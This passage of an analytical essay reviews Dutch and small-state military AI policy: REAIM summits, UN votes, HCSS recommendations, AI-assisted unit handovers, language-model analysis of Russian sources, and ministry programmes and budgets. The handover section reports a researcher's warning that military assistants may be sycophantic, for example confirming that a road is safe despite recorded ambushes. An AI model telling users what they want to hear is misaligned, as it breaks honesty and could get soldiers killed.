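Governments took up the first and third at the next summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, but left out the other three, as RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) explains. Each summit has ended with a non-binding document, and the two strongest powers have dropped out one after the other:

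| Summit | States endorsing the outcome | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | 58 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | 63 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 45 | No | No |

The Spanish foreign ministry's list of signatories to REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) includes Britain and France but not Russia, India or Israel. The declaration mentions general AI and superintelligence once, as examples of fast advances that may outpace the methods for checking whether AI is reliable and secure.

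The weaker support was not necessarily the hosts' fault. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reports that several delegates and attendees blamed tension between the United States and its European allies, which they said made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements.

The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the United Nations, where the General Assembly adopted their 2025 resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, according to UN records. The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024 but voted against this one, as did Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The American delegation objected that the text could lead towards global governance of military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

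The resolution led to a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026, the first under UN auspices on military AI and international security. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the United States stayed away and Russia's representative firmly opposed any binding measures. Participants reached no consensus on how to respond but largely agreed that more talks would be useful.

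Britain and France were easier to persuade on general principles than on nuclear weapons. Both joined Russia and the United States in voting against a separate 2025 resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems. According to RSIS, all the other nuclear-armed states opposed it or abstained. This is a discouraging precedent for limits on superintelligence, which governments may also regard as vital to their survival.

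The Dutch got the United States and China to endorse the same text in 2023, so the hope in the executive summary had some basis. Even without those two countries, the A Coruña document may be useful, because 45 governments can improve how their own armed forces test AI and train people to use it. An agreement to control superintelligence would achieve much less if it left out the countries most likely to build it.

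## Building capacity and working with companies

A state that wants to forecast conflicts or host talks on superintelligence needs people who understand AI, and a defence ministry that listens to them. Five of the report's seven recommendations are about how to organise this. De Spiegeleire and colleagues advise small and medium-sized force providers to:

- think about AI from the security they want to achieve, not from the forces, structures and partners they already have;
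- list AI applications that they can introduce quickly within existing structures, ideally with an "agent of change" to push them;
- start a dialogue with companies, researchers and others across the defence and security ecosystem, including about legal, ethical and privacy questions;
- keep up with the field, which they can't do without that ecosystem's help;
- give promising new options a fair chance against expensive established programmes with powerful supporters.

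The first two recommendations are in tension, since one is to set existing structures aside and the other is to seek "quick wins" that fit into them. A ministry can sensibly do both, since early successes win support for bigger changes and teach officials what the technology can do. But an official who has to show results within a year will choose applications that help existing departments, because those departments already have users, data and a budget. De Spiegeleire and his co-authors want the agent of change to favour prevention and resilience, where a ministry has the fewest existing structures to build on. They don't say what rank or budget that person would need to resist the easier choices.

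### Handing over a mission

One quick win might be to use AI when one unit replaces another, as happens regularly in long operations. This is one of the twelve uses of AI that De Spiegeleire and his co-authors describe. American forces call such a replacement a mission handoff and aim for "no discernible loss of continuity". Usually, members of the two units meet face to face, and the outgoing unit passes on a few documents it considers important.

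A lot of knowledge disappears at this point. The units have little time together, and sharing information afterwards is difficult. Conditions change, so nobody can be sure which facts will matter in three months. The outgoing soldiers are tired and want to go home. They also may not have collected the information their successors need, and much of what they did collect sits in badly organised files on laptops.

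The authors propose giving an AI system all the text that the outgoing unit produced during its deployment, including after-action reports, intelligence reports and briefing materials. The incoming unit could then put questions to the system throughout its own time in the area. If a patrol found a bridge blocked in the unit's fourth month, for example, an officer could ask for details that nobody would have thought to include in a folder of important documents, such as whether the previous unit ever found the bridge blocked, who cleared it and whether an attack followed.

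This would help with most of the problems. The outgoing soldiers would not have to guess what their successors need, and the state of their files would matter less. But the system could not provide what nobody wrote down, such as a sergeant's feeling that a local official was lying. A searchable record of a unit's knowledge would also be valuable to an enemy who stole it.

In 2017 the authors wrote that AI might offer this "in the short run". General-purpose language models can now answer questions about large collections of documents. According to the Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men*, the Dutch army is developing its own version of ChatGPT, called DefGPT, to help its operators in wartime. The institute's researcher Jonathan Kwik warns that such assistants may be sycophantic, meaning they tend to tell users what they want to hear. This could be deadly in a handover if, for example, an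 officer asks the system to confirm that a road is safe and it agrees, even though the old reports describe three ambushes there. Kwik recommends better design and better training. An obvious precaution for a handover system is to show the original report beside each answer.

### Beyond the golden triangle

The Netherlands has long developed military technology through a "golden triangle" of the defence ministry, research institutes and defence industry. De Spiegeleire and his co-authors think this will "no longer suffice" for AI, because most of the people advancing the field work outside the triangle. Defence organisations had a critical influence on AI research during the Cold War, but by 2017 the large technology companies were far ahead of them. If the three partners mostly talk to one another, they will learn about new developments late.

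The authors also have a more ambitious reason, which they take from *Platform Revolution*, a 2016 business book by Geoffrey Parker, Marshall Van Alstyne and Sangeet Paul Choudary. A platform company such as Airbnb or Uber connects outsiders who have something to offer each other and profits from their work, whereas a traditional company makes and sells its own product. The authors see this as a possible model for the network of outside partners they want defence organisations to encourage.

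According to the book, an industry is ready for this change when it has four features:

- it depends heavily on information;
- its gatekeepers can't easily expand their work;
- it has many separate participants;
- some participants know far more than others.

De Spiegeleire and his co-authors expect readers to object that defence is different: it depends on physical force, over which the state has a legitimate monopoly, a few suppliers sell to a few buyers, and secrecy is deliberate. They reply that this describes industrial-age defence, and that people in the transport business once thought Detroit's carmakers were safe from Silicon Valley.

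This reply is convincing for tasks like spotting disinformation or forecasting unrest, where outsiders can help, but not for shooting down missiles. Even with information tasks, a ministry may never discover that a helpful volunteer works for Russian intelligence, whereas an Airbnb guest who finds a dirty flat can complain and get a refund.

In the report's conclusion, the authors go further and recommend close ties with the largest technology companies. They write that a defence organisation is far more likely to achieve the effects politicians want through a "privileged relationship" with companies like Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft than through anything defence organisations were then doing. Their main evidence is Jigsaw's Redirect Method, which is very little support for such a strong claim. They also don't explain what would make the relationship privileged. It might mean early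 access to new models, shared data or the loan of engineers, but they don't explain why Google would offer any of these to the Netherlands before offering them to the United States.

De Spiegeleire and his co-authors have serious doubts about these companies. They ask whether people are comfortable with private firms "in the driver's seat", and question whether firms with strong commercial incentives will protect public values. In a footnote they observe that the big technology companies had so far been fairly reluctant to let their own governments co-opt them. But they don't expect governments to keep up with AI either. They hope that new kinds of institution will emerge to protect individuals, as nation states did in the industrial age. Until then, they want defence organisations to start the public discussion, though not necessarily to carry out whatever comes of it.

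These doubts weaken the case for a privileged relationship. If Google can resist Washington, a Dutch minister has little chance of directing it. A company that works closely with a ministry also learns what the ministry needs and can influence what it asks for. The ministry can reduce this risk by keeping control of its data, using several suppliers and employing its own experts. Such experts are useful because, according to the survey of Israel, companies often use AI as a sales pitch and outsiders can hardly ever verify their claims.

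The Dutch ministry's reliance on Palantir, an American company that sells software for combining and analysing data, shows how hard it can be to leave a supplier. The ministry is under political pressure to reduce that reliance. According to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands aims to replace Palantir with sovereign military AI system by 2028* (2026), it wants a military AI system under Dutch control by the middle of 2028, and that system might in time take over some of Palantir's main tasks. But the ministry has not set a date for ending the relationship. That caution is understandable, since cancelling a working system before testing its replacement could leave the ministry without either.

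### De Spiegeleire's experiment with Russian sources

De Spiegeleire has since tried to build some analytical capacity of this kind at his own institute, HCSS. With the Georgia Institute of Technology, HCSS ran RuBase, a three-year research programme on what analysts know about Russia, how they know it and how they could know more. He presented some of its findings in April 2023 to policymakers and experts, alongside Philip Breedlove, a former NATO supreme commander in Europe. By then ChatGPT had been released, and HCSS was asking whether AI could help the West avoid misreading Russia again, as it had before the 2022 invasion.

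Two years later, De Spiegeleire and Hryhorii Pavlenko used language models in *A Militarily Regenerated Russia as a Future Threat to NATO?* (2025) to study how well Russia can rebuild its armed forces and what it may intend towards NATO. They analysed more than 197,000 Russian-language documents, including newspapers, military periodicals, academic work, podcasts and posts by military bloggers. The title page credits models from Meta, OpenAI and Google alongside the two human authors.

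A keyword search for "tank" in such a collection would return far too much, so the researchers began with taxonomies, which are lists of categories and subcategories. They developed these by going back and forth between human experts and several language models. The taxonomy for rebuilding the armed forces covers manpower, industry, logistics, doctrine, technology and public support. A larger one for intentions covers military, political, economic, informational and technological signs, with each judged benign, malign or ambiguous. An analyst can then look for patterns in the sorted information and trace a conclusion back to the documents behind it.

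The results include details that a summary of official statements might miss. Russian sources described volunteers filling gaps in military transport, which suggests weaknesses in the army's own logistics. They also discussed taking parts from broken equipment and bringing old T-62 tanks out of storage. On NATO, they discussed plans for 10 to 15 new divisions near Russia's western borders. De Spiegeleire and Pavlenko found many signs that could point to preparations for a long confrontation, but the same sources often presented these measures as a defence against NATO. Because the documents record what Russians write about their armed forces, even a perfect reading of them could not establish what Russia's leaders have decided.

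Nobody knows how accurate the language models' reading was, and such models sometimes invent plausible statements. The researchers checked the output with other language models and a limited human review of small samples, but they call this validation "insufficient" for definitive policy conclusions. They describe the study as a proof of concept whose parts work together but have not been tried in the field. They report substantial progress since then on a fuller method for testing the results.

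Part of this problem takes fairly little work to fix. If experts reread 400 randomly chosen classifications and found 20 mistakes, the error rate for the whole collection would probably be between about 3% and 7%, or roughly 6,000 to 14,000 misclassified documents. An analyst could then decide whether a conclusion would still hold with that many mistakes. A summary of thousands of documents is harder to check, because the reader also has to know what the model left out.

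The study is encouraging for a small state in that the researchers needed no privileged relationship with Google or OpenAI. They mostly used commercial models that were available to any paying customer. They worked under a framework agreement between HCSS and the Royal Netherlands Army, and an army working with a research institute looks a lot like two corners of the golden triangle. The researchers added knowledge of Russia and a great deal of work on the categories, both of which a small country can provide.

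De Spiegeleire and Pavlenko also admit that better research is not enough on its own. They want to work with defence planners from the start and try different ways of presenting results, such as dashboards or analyses that researchers keep up to date. That would address a weakness of the 2017 report, which told ministries to think differently but gave them few tools for doing so.

### What the Dutch ministry has built

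The Dutch defence ministry has done several things that resemble the 2017 recommendations, but it wasn't necessarily following them. De Spiegeleire and his co-authors noted at the time that the ministry's October 2016 innovation agenda already stressed both AI and ecosystems.

In 2020 the ministry appointed a chief information officer with a seat on its executive board. In 2021 it launched DataLab, a unit that looks for problems AI might solve, turns promising experiments into working tools and gives the rest of the organisation a shared platform for building its own tools. One DataLab project uses image recognition to look for submarines in satellite pictures. DataLab is close to the agent of change that the authors wanted, although finding submarines is a conventional military task.

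The ministry's Data Science and AI Strategy for 2023–2027 is conventional in the same way. It has five areas of application: unmanned autonomous systems, decision support and intelligence, logistics and maintenance, business operations, and safety. Logistics and business operations belong to the second layer of the option table, so the ministry has moved part of its effort there from the first. Conflict prevention isn't among the five areas. The ministry's vision for 2035 does include resilience against hybrid threats, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, but it relies on keeping parliament and the public better informed to achieve this. Officials seem to have started from what the organisation already does, which the first recommendation warned against.

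The Dutch have followed the idea of a wider dialogue more closely. The ministry works with the Dutch AI Coalition, which began in 2019 and brings together government, companies, universities and civil society groups. The ELSA Lab Defence studies the ethical, legal and societal aspects of military AI, including what the public and defence staff think of the technology. Its research could eventually test whether people accept AI for prevention more readily than autonomous weapons, as De Spiegeleire and his co-authors hoped in 2017.

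The ministry has been more guarded about working with companies than De Spiegeleire and his co-authors were. The Royal Marechaussee, the Dutch military police, has a team that builds AI in-house, partly to stay independent of commercial suppliers. The ministry's most notable recent agreement is with Intelic, a specialist rather than a technology giant. It is investing in Intelic's NEXUS platform, which lets drones from different makers work together, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch military backs Intelic’s drone software with tens of millions of euros*. The contract is worth more than €30 million over three years and makes the Netherlands the first country to formally adopt a "software-first" approach to buying unmanned systems, according to Dutch IT Channel's *Defensie en Intelic bouwen software-fundament voor drones*.

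Under this approach, the ministry chooses the common software before it chooses the drones. It can then replace a drone that becomes outdated or too expensive without retraining everyone on a new control system. But the ministry also becomes more dependent on Intelic, so the terms on which it could keep or transfer the software matter a great deal. The agreement also puts Dutch money into combat AI, the category in the option table where De Spiegeleire and his colleagues advised small states to hold back.

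### Money for new options

Protecting new options from established programmes is probably the hardest recommendation to carry out. Admirals, shipyards and members of parliament support a programme for a new ship, while a proposal for forecasting software may have the support of only one official.

In their list of uses for AI, De Spiegeleire and his co-authors write that a ministry usually studies no more than three or four options in detail before buying a new capability, and that even this can take 12 to 18 months. An unusual idea without a sponsor is unlikely to be among those options. They suggest that AI could make the analysis faster and more rigorous. If it did, a ministry could examine more options, although the proposal that came out best could still be voted down.

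In February 2026 the three Dutch coalition parties agreed to spend 10% of the defence budget on innovation in the longer term, which would have meant nearly €2.9 billion. The government's later defence white paper applied the 10% only to the smaller investment budget. In *€2 Billion less for military innovation*, van der Ceelen (2026) reports that this leaves about €950 million, a third of the original figure. The ministry confirmed the calculation but did not explain the change. Hans Huigen, the director of the Dutch defence industry association, said that 10% of the whole budget is a lot of money when the armed forces have other urgent needs.

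Large purchases continued in the meantime. In July 2026 the Netherlands agreed to buy amphibious transport ships with Britain for up to €2.5 billion, and to invest with ten NATO partners in replacing the alliance's AWACS radar aircraft, as Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Government signs multi-billion defence deal at Nato summit*. The ships could cost about 80 times as much as the Intelic agreement, so a small overrun on one large project could easily consume the money for several new, smaller ones. The difference in cost doesn't by itself show that the ministry neglects software, because ships are expensive and programs are cheap to copy.

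A growing defence industry may add to the pressure. *Dutch defense-industry plan targets 40% growth, €15 billion revenue by 2030* (Ruitenberg, 2026) describes a Dutch plan from November 2026 to raise the industry's revenue by 40%, to €15 billion, by 2030. Some of that growth could come from AI companies, but it would also give established manufacturers more workers and more political influence when they compete with newcomers for orders.

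The government's plan for a defence innovation agency, modelled on the Pentagon's DARPA, is the most promising answer so far. Such an agency could fund and advocate for ideas that no branch of the armed forces has requested. It would need a budget that the army, navy and air force can't draw on when they run short of ammunition.
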